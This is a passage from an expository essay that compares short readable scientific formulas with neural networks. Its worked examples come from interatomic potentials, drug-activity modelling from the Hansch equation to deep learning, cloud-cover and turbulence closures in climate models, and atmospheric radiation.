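Deng and colleagues partly corrected the softening by multiplying CHGNet's energies for a lithium compound by a constant, fitted to a DFT calculation for a single arrangement of atoms. On average, predicted forces rose from 86% to 97% of their correct size. But the average force error fell only from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per Å, because most of it was not systematic. Fine-tuning, or continuing to train the whole network on new data, reduced the error to 0.125 eV per Å with just ten arrangements. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned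 Interatomic Potentials* (2025) also reports better predictions outside the training data after fine-tuning, in cases ranging from battery materials to boundaries between solids and liquids.

The softening is probably much smaller in newer potentials. Their much lower heat conduction errors show that they reproduce the curvature of the energy surface better, at least near the atoms' resting positions. Some are also reasonably accurate further from them. One potential in *ILMlip* predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 °C.

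### The theory behind the training data

Most of the errors in this section are measured against DFT, which is itself sometimes wrong. For one of copper's elastic constants, Zuo and colleagues calculated 88 gigapascals with DFT, and Varughese and colleagues' paper gives a reference value of 79, while experiments give 82. Zuo and colleagues also calculated that creating a vacancy takes 1.15 eV, compared with a measured 1.29 eV, so a network that reproduced their calculations perfectly would still underestimate this energy by 11%. GP1's errors of up to 7% on the elastic constants are about as large as the errors in DFT, which was used to generate its training data.

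Lysogorskiy and colleagues point out that these networks differ from most machine learning because they stand in for laws that physicists already know. The basic equations of DFT fit on a page, but nobody can foresee their solutions for a piece of metal. The main advantage of networks trained on DFT is speed, since they offer no gain in accuracy over the theory. With unlimited computing time, scientists could use DFT for every simulation. They can also check a network's prediction by running DFT on a small part of the sample, which is how Deng and colleagues measured the softening.

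## Drug activity from the Hansch equation to deep learning

Physicists can check a network's predicted forces between atoms with a quantum calculation, but no calculation gives a drug's effect on an animal, so chemists have to make the molecule and test it. Structure-activity modelling tries to predict which molecules are worth making from their structures. The predicted quantity may be the drug's potency or a property such as how fast the liver breaks it down. Chemists usually state potency as $\log(1/C)$, where $C$ is the concentration that produces a standard response, so an increase of one unit means that a tenth of the concentration produces the same response.

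### The Hansch equation

In the early 1960s Corwin Hansch, a chemist at Pomona College in California, was studying plant hormones that shared one parent molecule and differed only in the small groups attached to it. Hansch's equation for such a family is

$$\log\frac{1}{C} = -k_1\pi^2 + k_2\pi + k_3\sigma + k_4.$$

The term $\pi$ measures how much the added group changes the molecule's fat-solubility. To find it, chemists shake the molecule with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and measure $P$, the concentration in the octanol divided by the concentration in the water. $\pi$ is $\log P$ for the altered molecule minus $\log P$ for the parent. Lecture slides by the chemist Hugo Kubinyi give 0.71 for a chlorine atom on a benzene ring, which makes $P$ about five times larger, and −0.67 for a hydroxyl group, which cuts it to about a fifth. The term $\sigma$ measures how strongly the group pulls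 electrons away from the rest of the molecule. Chemists fit the four constants by ordinary regression.

Both terms matter. In a classic series of amines that Kubinyi lists, moving a methyl group to the next position on the ring makes the drug about seven times as potent. The methyl group's $\pi$ is almost the same in both positions (0.51 and 0.52), so fat solubility alone cannot explain the difference.

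Hansch (1969) wrote in *A Quantitative Approach to Biochemical Structure-Activity Relationships* that the squared term was the hardest step. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that potency rises steadily with fat-solubility, although chemists who lengthened a drug's carbon chain had a saying, "ethyl, propyl, butyl, futile". Hansch reasoned that a molecule with very low fat-solubility cannot get through cell membranes, while one with very high fat-solubility sticks to the first fat or protein it reaches. When he simulated molecules crossing 20 barriers in a row, the amount that reached the end rose and then fell as $\log P$ increased, roughly following a parabola.

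Thirteen barbiturates that put mice to sleep show how a chemist can use the equation. For these drugs, $\sigma$ was unnecessary, and Hansch used $\log P$ itself instead of $\pi$:

$$\log\frac{1}{C} = -0.44(\log P)^2 + 1.58\log P + 1.93.$$

The curve's correlation with the measurements was 0.969. It peaks where its slope is zero, at $\log P = 1.58/(2 \times 0.44) \approx 1.8$. A barbiturate with a $\log P$ of 0.8 therefore needs about 2.7 times the dose of one at the peak. Each extra CH₂ unit in a carbon chain adds about 0.5 to $\log P$, so a chemist could bring this barbiturate to the peak by adding two. Adding four would raise $\log P$ to 2.8, where the required dose is about the same as at 0.8.

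The best value also suggests what limits the drug. It averaged about 2 across 16 sets of sleep-inducing drugs, which have to travel through the body to the brain. It was near 6 for drugs that stop one large group of bacteria from growing in a dish. These drugs travel only a very short distance, so sticking to fat matters much less.

Some of Hansch's conclusions had weaker support. For 16 compounds that strengthen an insecticide, he tried several versions of $\sigma$ and got the best fit with one that describes free-radical reactions. He took this as evidence that the compounds work through such a reaction. But he had fitted five constants to data on 16 compounds, and he expected "some muttering" about that.

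### Why the equation works only within families

Molecules from one family probably reach the same protein and attach to it in the same way. Everything the equation leaves out, such as the shape of the protein's pocket, is then nearly the same for all of them, so the constant $k_4$ can account for it. The constant changes with the parent molecule. Hansch found that barbiturates slowed the use of oxygen by cells about six times as effectively as alcohols with the same fat-solubility, a difference that $\pi$ and $\sigma$ don't predict.

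A single equation can cover very different molecules if their effect is nonspecific. Hansch found that a straight line in $\log P$ accounted for about 94% of the variation in potency in data from 1901 on 51 substances that make tadpoles unconscious, including alcohols, ketones and esters. Most modern drugs are supposed to act on one protein and not on others, so their exact shape matters much more.

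Short laws for drugs therefore exist, but each holds for one family of drugs and one test, and nobody has found a short formula that covers all families. Quantum mechanics governs one step, the binding of a drug to a protein, and Dirac's complaint about insoluble equations applies to that step. Scientists do not have a complete set of equations for the drug's whole effect on a body.

### Random forests, deep networks and the Merck challenge

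Drug companies have test results for tens of thousands of molecules from many families. To use them all, modellers replaced $\pi$ and $\sigma$ with thousands of simpler descriptors, such as the number of times a molecule contains a nitrogen and an oxygen five bonds apart. Random forests can handle that many inputs with little tuning, and became the standard method in the 2000s.

In 2012 the drug company Merck ran a public contest with 15 of its own data sets, each covering about 2,000 to 50,000 molecules. Contestants trained their models on the first 75% of the molecules Merck had tested and predicted the results for the rest. Predicting the later molecules is harder than predicting a random quarter, because chemists move on to new kinds of molecule. Merck scored entries by $R^2$, the squared correlation between predictions and measurements, which has a maximum of 1. The winning entry, a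 combination of deep neural networks and other methods, averaged 0.49, compared with 0.42 for a random forest.

Ma, Sheridan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, then tested deep networks on their own:

| $R^2$ on Merck's data | Random forest | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 contest sets | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| Average of 15 further sets | 0.361 | 0.411 |
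| Fat-solubility (50,000 molecules) | 0.685 | 0.822 |
| Breakdown by liver enzymes in a test tube (2,092 molecules) | 0.631 | 0.687 |
| Share of a dose that reaches a rat's blood (7,821 molecules) | 0.098 | 0.168 |

The additional sets are a fairer test than the contest sets, which the team had used to choose the network's settings. The network beat the forest on 13 of the 15 sets in each group. A network with a single layer of 12 neurons matched the forest on average, so the improvement came from making networks much larger.

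Both models in this comparison are black boxes, since people can't read a random forest with 100 trees either. The results therefore don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using a legible model. Even the better model was often inaccurate. Ma and colleagues still consider a model with an $R^2$ of about 0.3 useful, because a company choosing among thousands of molecules only needs to improve its odds.

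### Activity cliffs

All these models rely on similar molecules having similar effects. Pairs that break this rule are called activity cliffs. Changing a single atom can make a drug bind 10, 100 or even 1,000 times more or less strongly, according to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*

van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, compared 24 methods on data for 30 proteins. They counted two molecules as a cliff if at least one of three measures rated them 90% or more similar and their potencies differed at least tenfold. Every method struggled with cliffs. The best on average was a support vector machine, a method from the 1990s that predicts from a weighted comparison with training examples. Its inputs were fingerprints, which are hand-designed lists of the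 small groups of atoms in a molecule. Deep networks that learned directly from a molecule's atoms and bonds, or from its formula as text, did worse. The best network was a plain one that used the same fingerprints.

This result is striking because two of the three similarity measures used fingerprints of this kind, one for the whole molecule and one for its core. The methods that did best therefore received almost identical inputs for the two molecules in many of the cliff pairs.

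The support vector machine's error on cliff molecules was on average only 0.08 log units higher than its error on all test molecules, and at most 0.32 higher. These figures come from a 2023 correction by van Tilborg and colleagues, which fixed a software bug and left the conclusions unchanged. The average difference understates the problem because cliff molecules made up 9% to 54% of each data set, so their errors also raised the overall error.

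Small data sets probably explain part of the networks' weakness. The largest of the 30 had 3,657 molecules. Van Tilborg and colleagues mention another analysis, of cliffs in physical and chemical properties, in which deep networks did better than simpler methods on a set of about 20,000 molecules.

Older methods also do well in some comparisons. *Validating the validation* reanalysed a large study that had favoured deep learning and found support vector machines competitive. *Graph-Theoretic Models for the Prediction of Molecular Measurements* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.89 for classical models on solubility in water, against 0.86 for the best deep network. For drugs that block the enzyme BACE, the classical models reached 0.71, against 0.84. The classical and deep-learning results come from different splits of the data, so the small difference on solubility means little, but the larger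 one on BACE is more likely to be real.

Many developers now combine the two approaches. *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (2025) describes a network that learns to calculate hand-designed descriptors before it trains on drug data. *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026) describes the same method with fingerprints.

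### The blind challenges of 2025 and 2026

In a blind challenge, such as the protein contest CASP, teams predict results that the organisers have kept secret. *A computational community blind challenge on pan-coronavirus drug discovery data* (MacDermott-Opeskin, Scheen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that used unpublished results from an antiviral drug project. Teams predicted how strongly molecules block an enzyme from each of two coronaviruses, how the body would handle the molecules, and how they sit in the enzyme's pocket.

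The top three entries for potency had average errors of 0.509, 0.516 and 0.517 log units, according to *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning and Classical Modeling Approaches*. A typical prediction was therefore wrong by a factor of about three. The leading entry was a network first trained on about 842 million molecules, and the third combined several kinds of model, including random forests. Each average is uncertain by about 0.02, so the challenge does not show which of the three approaches is best.

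The ExpansionRx challenge was larger, with more than 370 teams and 25,000 measurements on over 7,000 compounds, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026). It covered properties such as absorption and breakdown in the body. Merck came second with a network that learned several properties at once. The start-up Inductive Bio came first, according to a second summary by Collaborative Drug Discovery.

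Deep networks usually lead the current challenges, especially when they are pretrained on other data, but hand-designed descriptors are still widely used. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* reports the same pattern for toxicity, where a deep network won a major contest in 2015 but most researchers kept using their descriptors.

### Noise, scarce data and missing biology

Three things limit the accuracy of every model in this field, readable or not. One is noise in the laboratory tests. Suppose that potency measurements are typically off by 0.5 log units, a readable model by 0.4 and a network by 0.2. If these errors are independent, their squares add up, so the measured errors are

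$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.64 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.54.$$

The network is twice as close to the truth, but its measured error is only 16% lower. Noise in the test data therefore hides some of a network's advantage. Noise in the training data reduces the advantage itself, because a flexible model needs many more examples to tell fine detail from random error. In 2012 Christian Kramer and colleagues compared repeated measurements in a public database and estimated that even a perfect model could reach an $R^2$ of only about 0.81 on such data. *Mol-JEPA* (2026) lists noisy results among the reasons to distrust older benchmarks.

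Scarce data are a separate problem, because even perfect measurements of 600 molecules cover few of the possible structures. In the antiviral challenge, solubility and breakdown by the liver were harder to predict, and Health Tech World's *Global AI challenge tests Covid drug discovery* gives sparse or noisy training data as the likely cause. *ChemProp multi-task models for predicting ADME properties in the Polaris challenge* (2025) describes a network trained only on public data that came second of 39 entries in that part of the challenge. The one entry that beat it had private data. Scarcity also makes it hard to find new kinds of drug. In *CACHE Challenge #3* (2025), 23 groups picked 1,739 candidates to bind a coronavirus protein. More than 85% of the candidates were chemically new, but the best of those confirmed by experiment resembled known compounds.

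Under the description-length rule, a few hundred measurements justify only a few parameters, so short formulas have an advantage. Neural networks can partly overcome this limit by training on related data first, whereas a Hansch equation for one family of compounds cannot use results from another.

The third limit is biology that the model's inputs leave out. Merck's rat data are the clearest example. The share of a dose that reaches the blood depends on the rat's gut and liver as well as on the drug, but the models' only input was the drug's structure. The forest's $R^2$ was 0.098 and the network's 0.168, so at least 83% of the variation remained unexplained. The test-tube data on liver enzymes covered about a quarter as many molecules and gave an $R^2$ above 0.6, so a shortage of data can't be the main reason for the low scores. Noise may contribute, since measurements in live animals vary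 a good deal.

Giving up legibility gains little where these limits dominate, because a network lacks the missing information too. It gains more where measurements are plentiful and the property depends mainly on the molecule itself, as fat-solubility does. The size of that gain is uncertain, because neither the Merck study nor the leading results from the recent challenges include a carefully built readable model.

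### What chemists want besides a score

The structural biologist Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, sees no need for a readable model. In People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026), he points out that drug regulators require evidence that a medicine is safe and effective, but not a full explanation of how it works. Daniela Rhodes, another structural biologist, replies that a good prediction is still only a prediction. She notes that many drugs were tested mainly on men in a limited age range, so data on how other people respond are often lacking.

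Regulators judge a finished drug, but a medicinal chemist has to decide which molecule to make next. Hansch complained that a computer's list of several thousand compounds active against malaria was "completely bewildering", because it gave a chemist no way to reason about them. A chemist can use an equation that relates potency to fat-solubility to decide which way to change the molecule and when to stop. Kubinyi quotes the medicinal chemist Robin Ganellin, who thought Hansch's work on fat-solubility had done more for the field than any other development because it "changed the way of thinking".

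A chemist can get some of this guidance from a black box by having it score hundreds of small changes to a molecule. But the most valuable small changes are often activity cliffs, where predictions are least reliable. Some developers are trying to make the networks easier to read. *MolLedger* (2026) presents a network that adds up separate contributions to make its prediction, so a chemist can see each one. If the network attributes a drug's rapid breakdown to one group of atoms, the chemist knows what to replace first, but still has to make the new molecule to find out whether the network was right.

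## Turbulence and clouds, where equations and neural networks compete directly

Climate researchers have tested carefully built formulas for cloud cover against the best neural networks on the same data, and turbulence researchers have begun to run similar tests. Drug researchers have rarely done so. A better formula would be useful immediately in both climate and turbulence research, because climate models already rely on short hand-written rules for clouds and eddies. These rules are a leading source of uncertainty in climate projections.

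### Why climate models need closures

Physicists have known the equations for the flow of air and water since the nineteenth century. A climate model solves them on a grid, and a run that covers several decades usually has cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide, because smaller cells would take too much computing time. Most clouds and eddies are smaller than that, so the model uses a rule, called a closure or parameterization, to estimate their average effect from quantities it does calculate.

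Closures are necessary because the flow equations contain products of velocities, and the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. Suppose the wind blows at 10 metres per second in half of a cell and the other half is calm. The average wind is 5, and its square is 25, but the average of the squared wind is 50. The missing part is

$$\tau = \overline{u^2} - \bar{u}^2,$$

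where $u$ is the wind speed and a bar means an average over the cell. A model that stores only the average wind cannot calculate $\tau$, because it has no record of how the wind varies inside the cell.

Clouds raise the same problem. They form where the relative humidity reaches about 100%, so a cell with an average humidity of 80% can still be partly cloudy. The model needs the cloudy fraction of the cell to calculate how much sunlight reaches the ground.

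Turbulence and clouds therefore fit Dirac's description of chemistry, but averaging adds another difficulty. Two cells with the same averages can contain different clouds, so even the best possible closure, readable or not, would make some errors. (Whole-forecast networks such as GraphCast have no separate closures.)

### An equation for cloud cover

Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) compared formulas and neural networks on the same task and data in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*. Their data came from global simulations of 40 days in 2016 and 40 days in 2020, on a 2.5-kilometre grid fine enough to show individual storms. They averaged the simulation output over cells about 80 kilometres wide. Each model then predicted what share of a cell was cloudy, using up to 24 quantities such as temperature, humidity and wind speed.

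They began by refitting three existing closures to these data. One of them, the Sundqvist closure, is the standard rule in the climate model ICON. It makes cloud cover increase with relative humidity above a threshold. Even a linear formula in humidity and temperature was more accurate. According to Beucler and colleagues, the refitted Sundqvist closure had a typical error of up to 25 percentage points. Someone who took it as the best legible model would have overestimated the accuracy lost to legibility about eightfold.

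The team then looked for a better formula with symbolic regression. The search programs could use only about three to six inputs, so neural networks chose the inputs. Starting from none, the team repeatedly added whichever input improved a network's predictions most. The first five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature, and the rate at which humidity changes with height. The searches produced about 600 formulas. From the accurate ones, the team picked those that were readable and obeyed most of seven physical rules, for example that more humidity should never reduce cloud cover. With rounded constants, the best formula for the cloudy share of a cell is

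$$0.44 + 1.16h - 0.0145t + 2.03h^2 + 0.00066\,t^2h + 0.2\,g^2(g+3) - \frac{1}{q_w/1.16 + q_i/0.31 + 1.06}.$$

Here $h$ is the relative humidity (as a fraction) minus 0.60, $t$ is the temperature minus 257 kelvin, and $g$ is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height. The amounts of cloud water and cloud ice, $q_w$ and $q_i$, are in milligrams per kilogram of air. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1, and a cell with no cloud water or ice has no clouds.

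For a cell at 257 kelvin and 80% humidity, with no change in humidity with height and 10 milligrams of cloud water, the formula gives a cloud cover of 65%. If the 10 milligrams are ice instead, it gives 72%. The formula is almost four times as sensitive to small amounts of ice as to small amounts of water. The team traced this to the simulation, in which large local amounts of ice are rare, so a given average amount of ice usually covers more of the cell than the same amount of water.

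The term in $g$ represents the thin, low sheets of cloud that form over cool oceans, which climate models have long had too few of. It adds the most, 0.8, when relative humidity falls by 200 percentage points per kilometre of height. Humidity falls this steeply only through shallow layers, such as the one just above these clouds.

Being able to read the formula also let the researchers find a mistake in it. In about 1% of the samples, it predicted more cloud cover as the air became drier. They used the formula's slope to work out exactly where this happens, then corrected it by setting a minimum for the humidity, with no loss of accuracy. The 24-input network made a similar mistake at humidities above 95%, but that mistake would be hard to correct in the same way.

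### Where the network's advantage comes from

The table gives errors on data that the models had not trained on. The squared errors for the networks with four and five inputs follow from their reported $R^2$ values of 0.944 and 0.962.

| Model | Inputs | Squared error | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear formula | up to 10 | 250 | 15.8 |
| Best polynomial | up to 10 | 191 | 13.8 |
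| Formula from symbolic regression (11 parameters) | 5 | 104 | 10.2 |
| Network | 4 | 97 | 9.8 |
| Network | 5 | 66 | 8.1 |
| Network | 10 | 35 | 5.9 |
| Network | 24 | 30.5 | 5.5 |

Using the legible formula instead of the full network therefore adds about 73 to the squared error, or 4.7 percentage points to the typical error. The formula still has an $R^2$ of 0.94, so it explains most of the variation in cloud cover. A network with the same five inputs as the formula has a squared error of 66, so about half of the added error comes from the form of the equation and the other half from leaving out the full network's 19 extra inputs.

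Some of this loss of accuracy probably comes from weak search programs rather than a limit on what people can read. A person could follow a formula with seven inputs, but the programs could not use that many. The best formula also came from a search on only 5,000 random samples, while the networks trained on the whole training set. *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation* (2026) also runs its search on only part of its data, because symbolic regression works poorly on large samples.

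The formula did worst on thin, high ice clouds. Separate formulas for four kinds of cloud described the ice clouds better, but together they had 33 parameters and a higher overall squared error of 113, so the team kept the single formula.

The description-length rule would favour the network by a wide margin. Cutting the squared error from 104 to 66 saves about a third of a bit on each of about 290 million samples, or some 95 million bits. A network with 9,345 parameters, the size of one that Beucler and colleagues describe, would take about 130,000 bits to state. Neighbouring cells are far from independent, but they would have to be extremely repetitive to reverse this result.

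However, all these errors are measured against a simulation whose 2.5-kilometre grid is still too coarse to show shallow clouds properly. Some of the network's advantage may come from reproducing the simulation's mistakes more closely.

### Retuning on new data

To get closer to real weather, Grundner and colleagues tested the models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. The clouds in ERA5 differ in water and ice content from those in the storm simulations. Without retuning, every model did badly, with an $R^2$ below 0.15, though the networks did much better than the polynomials.

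The team then retuned each model on a single column of air at a single moment. The formula now had the lowest squared error, 148, compared with 200 for the best networks. When the team used the same column at 32 moments spread over a year, the networks with five and six inputs again had lower errors than the formula, by about 35. With 100 columns and 1,368 moments, the models ranked as they had on the original data, and the formula's error was about 62.

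The formula was therefore better only when the new data were very scarce. A column supplies at most 27 values, one per grid layer, which is enough to adjust about ten constants but not thousands. This matters because direct observations of clouds are often sparse and noisy.

### The equation in a working climate model

A closure that does well on stored data can still fail in a running climate model, because its errors change the simulated weather, which supplies its later inputs. A later section covers NeuralGCM, which trains a network inside a running model. In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) replaced the Sundqvist closure in ICON with their formula.

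They then had a computer adjust 24 constants, ten of them in the formula, until ICON's average climate matched satellite and other observations as closely as possible. The search began with two-day simulations, which reveal some errors quickly and with little computing, and moved on to runs of a week, a month and a year. The team tuned a version with the old closure in the same way, so that the new formula would not be the only one to benefit from better tuning.

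In simulations of 1979 to 1999, the formula reduced the typical error in average cloud cover from 11.7 to 9.9 percentage points, or by 15%. The improvements were largest over oceans with a lot of low cloud:

| Region | Reduction in cloud cover error |
|---|---|
| Southern Ocean | 76% |
| West of Australia | 53% |
| Off Chile and Peru | 50% |
| Off Morocco | 42% |
| Off California | 24% |
| Off Namibia and Angola | 20% |

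The errors in temperature and rainfall hardly changed, and the error in water vapour rose slightly. The old version already had too much cloud over Canada and Greenland, and the formula added more.

A network closure would have been harder to tune this way because its parameters have no separate physical meanings. The team did not run a network in ICON, so the experiment shows that the formula beats the old closure but not how much accuracy it loses compared with a network.

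Grundner and colleagues also ran the model for 20 years with the sea surface 4 kelvin warmer, to check whether the formula still gives plausible results in a hotter climate. Cloud tops rose, low clouds became scarcer in the tropics and at middle latitudes, and total cloud cover fell by 1.65%. Together, these cloud changes added 0.53 watts of heating per square metre for each kelvin of warming. Most of the changes agree with observed trends or with other climate models, but nobody has measurements from such a climate, so the run can't test the formula's accuracy.

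### A formula for eddies

The closure problem for eddies is to estimate $\tau$ from the average flow. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, describe how researchers found a good formula in several steps. In 2020, Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton used a computer search to find a short formula for ocean eddies. It reproduced the pattern of $\tau$ accurately, but simulations using it became unstable unless they weakened its effect. In 2024, Jakhar's group found the same kind of formula for several other flows and showed that it was the start of a Taylor series, which approximates a function by adding terms based on its slope, curvature and so on.

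One dimension is enough to see where the formula comes from. Suppose the wind changes steadily across a cell of width $\Delta$, so that $u = \bar{u} + sx$, where $s$ is the slope and $x$ is the distance from the centre. The average of $x^2$ over the cell is $\Delta^2/12$, so

$$\tau = \overline{u^2} - \bar{u}^2 = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}s^2.$$

If the wind rises from 5 to 15 metres per second across the cell, $\tau$ is $100/12$, or about 8.3. In two dimensions, the formula becomes

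$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\sum_k \frac{\partial \bar{u}_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial \bar{u}_j}{\partial x_k},$$

where $i$ and $j$ each stand for one of the two directions.

This formula gets the pattern of $\tau$ right but the energy wrong. In a real flow, energy passes in both directions between large swirls and small ones. The rate at which the large-scale flow loses energy to small eddies is $-\sum_{ij} \tau_{ij}\,\partial\bar{u}_i/\partial x_j$. One can write the four slopes of a two-dimensional flow as a table,

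$$G = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & -a \end{pmatrix},$$

whose diagonal entries cancel because the fluid cannot be compressed. With the formula above, the energy loss is proportional to the sum of the diagonal entries of $G^2G^{T}$, where $G^{T}$ is $G$ with its rows and columns swapped. But $G^2$ is just the number $a^2 + bc$ times the identity matrix, so this sum is $(a^2+bc)(a-a) = 0$. The formula transfers no energy at any point, whatever the flow.

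For their 2025 search, Jakhar and colleagues let the computer choose from 930 possible terms, using 100 snapshots of each simulated flow. Earlier searches had asked only how well a formula reproduced $\tau$. By that test, accuracy stopped improving noticeably after the unstable formula, so the searches ended there. The new search also scored how well each formula reproduced the transfer of energy in both directions. It added one more term, which turned out to be the next term in the Taylor series:

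$$\frac{\Delta^4}{288}\sum_{k,l} \frac{\partial^2 \bar{u}_i}{\partial x_k \partial x_l}\frac{\partial^2 \bar{u}_j}{\partial x_k \partial x_l}.$$

The longer formula's correlation with the true $\tau$ was about 0.99. Simulations that used it were stable and reproduced how often extreme swirls occur, which the standard closures failed to do. The grid size sets all the formula's coefficients, so none are fitted.

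Jakhar and colleagues write that this closure "could have been derived analytically decades ago". Researchers had mostly ignored formulas of this kind because the short version was unstable and nobody was sure why. They preferred closures that treat small eddies as extra friction, which are stable but reproduce the pattern of $\tau$ poorly. The earlier searches for a short formula for eddies failed because they scored candidates by the wrong criterion, not because no such formula exists.

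The formula still has serious limits. Jakhar and colleagues tested it only on two-dimensional flow, a simplified stand-in for the atmosphere and ocean. The formula reproduced about 62% of the average energy transfer. Simulations were stable only when the grid was fine enough to capture 80% of the enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid spins. The formula's second derivatives can also be awkward to calculate in a working model.

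*Data-driven modeling of multiscale phenomena with applications to fluid turbulence* (2025) finds that the formula still does not describe the energy transfer accurately. It instead tracks the stress from the small eddies as an additional quantity with its own equation, and reports that only this larger model predicted everything tested. *Physics-informed data-driven inference of an interpretable equivariant LES model* (2026) compares the larger model with Jakhar and colleagues' formula and three standard closures. The comparison includes no neural network, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by keeping the model legible.

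### Formulas and networks in three dimensions

Friess, Prakash and Evans (2026), in *Discovery of Sparse Invariant Subgrid-Scale Closures via Dissipation-Controlled Training*, compared a formula with 14 coefficients to a neural network with 308 parameters for three-dimensional turbulence. They trained both on the same single snapshot of a simulated flow. Both models had the same physical symmetries built in, so that rotating the whole flow, for example, rotates the predicted stresses with it.

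On stored data, the network reproduced $\tau$ slightly better than formulas of this kind at every grid size. In running simulations, the network was better on turbulence like that in the training data, but some of the formulas matched or beat it on flow through a channel.

The hardest test was flow over a row of hills, where the fluid separates from the surface behind each hill and reattaches farther along. The table gives the separation and reattachment points, measured in hill heights from the crest, with a fully detailed simulation as the reference.

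| Model | Separation, coarse grid | Reattachment, coarse grid | Separation, fine grid | Reattachment, fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.18 | 5.1 | 0.18 | 5.1 |
| Network | 0.14 | 4.7 | 0.22 | 4.8 |
| Formula | 0.15 | 4.5 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Standard closure | 0.28 | 4.3 | 0.25 | 4.5 |

Both the formula and the network were more accurate than the standard closure. The formula was slightly better at predicting where the flow separates, and the network at predicting where it reattaches. The formula also takes less than half as much arithmetic as the network (437 operations per evaluation, against 1,052), which matters because a simulation evaluates its closure at every point and every step.

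These results may make the formula look better than it is. The network had only 20 hidden neurons, and a larger one trained on more varied flows might well be more accurate. Friess and colleagues also tried several versions of the formula, and the best version depended on the flow. Removing more terms improved predictions for a decaying vortex but worsened them for the channel. An engineer who had to choose one version in advance would therefore get lower accuracy overall than the best result for each flow suggests.

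Other recent formulas have been compared with weaker alternatives. In *Data-driven Symbolic Closure for Turbulence Modeling in the Lattice Boltzmann Framework*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a formula from data on two simple flows that also worked for a channel flow not in its training data. It outperformed the Smagorinsky closure, a friction rule from 1963.

Networks can also help researchers find formulas. When the only data are measurements of the flow itself, a search has to run a fluid simulation to score each candidate formula, and it may take thousands of generations of candidates. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data*, avoid most of this work by training a network first. They use Breiman's shuffling test to see which inputs matter, then fit a formula to the network's outputs. *Maximum updraft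 velocity beyond CAPE* (2026) similarly uses networks to pick inputs that remain useful across different storm simulations, then searches for equations for the speed of rising air in storms.

### Sunlight and tropical rain

Small models do much worse at predicting how sunlight heats the air. Physicists have equations for this, but solving them takes so much computing time that many weather models solve them only occasionally or on a coarser grid. Beucler and colleagues trained networks to imitate the standard calculation. Their test treats that calculation's results as the truth, so the gain is in speed, as with networks trained on DFT.

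The models had to predict the heating at 127 heights from 26 quantities at each height. In clear, dry air a short law is nearly enough, because each layer absorbs a fixed share of the light that reaches it. If each layer absorbs 1%, about 90% of the light is left after ten layers. With several layers of cloud, light bounces up and down between them, so the heating at one height depends on the clouds at all the others.

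A linear formula gave reasonable results in clear air but failed with layered cloud. Plain neural networks had squared errors of about 0.2 to 0.4 in clear air and 0.7 to 1.0 with layered cloud, in units of (kelvin per day)². Networks that combined information only from nearby heights did worse, with errors of at least 0.95 even in clear air.

The most successful small network copied the structure of the physics. It passes information down through the atmosphere using one rule at every height, then back up using another. It predicts how much light travels in each direction, and a standard equation calculates heating from the difference. With 54,786 parameters, its error was below 0.1 even with layered cloud, and it rivalled general-purpose networks about ten times its size. A physicist can follow how information moves through the network but cannot read the rules it learned.

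More detailed information makes a larger difference for tropical rain than in the cloud study. Beucler and colleagues predicted the rainfall in cells about 140 kilometres wide. Networks given only the average conditions in each cell reached an $R^2$ of about 0.5. Adding the averages from the previous half hour raised this to about 0.7, and adding a detailed map of the moisture inside the cell raised it to about 0.9. A climate model doesn't have such a map, so its closure could use only the averages and their recent history.

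The comparison included no short formula, so it is unknown how much accuracy a legible theory of rain would lose. But the best network compressed the 1,024-point map into two numbers, which describe how the storms in a cell are organised, before predicting the rain. A short description of that organisation may therefore exist, but calculating the two numbers and turning them into rainfall currently takes a network with more than a million parameters.

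## Record weather and other tests outside the training data

Most of the tests so far used new cases that resembled the training data. Defenders of short laws think such tests miss the laws' main advantage, which is that they keep working outside the range of the training data. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to calculate the position of an unknown planet that was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later predicted another planet, close to the Sun, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists. Newton's law of gravity is slightly inaccurate so close to the Sun, and Einstein's theory explains Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

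A short formula can fail badly outside the data it was fitted to. Near zero, $x - x^3/6$ closely approximates $\sin x$. At $x = 1$ it gives 0.833, while $\sin x$ is 0.841. But at $x = 6$ it gives $6 - 36 = -30$, while $\sin x$ is $-0.28$. Someone with a few measurements between $-1$ and 1, each uncertain by 0.01, could hardly tell $x - x^3/6$ from $\sin x$. A crude model that repeated its value at $x = 1$ for every larger $x$ would be wrong by only 1.1 at $x = 6$, while the short formula is wrong by almost 30. Brevity helps with extrapolation only if the formula has the right form, and the data may not show whether it does.

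Weather forecasting is the largest practical test of this defence, because forecasters use both physical equations and neural networks every day, and the weather regularly breaks records.

### How physical models and networks forecast the weather

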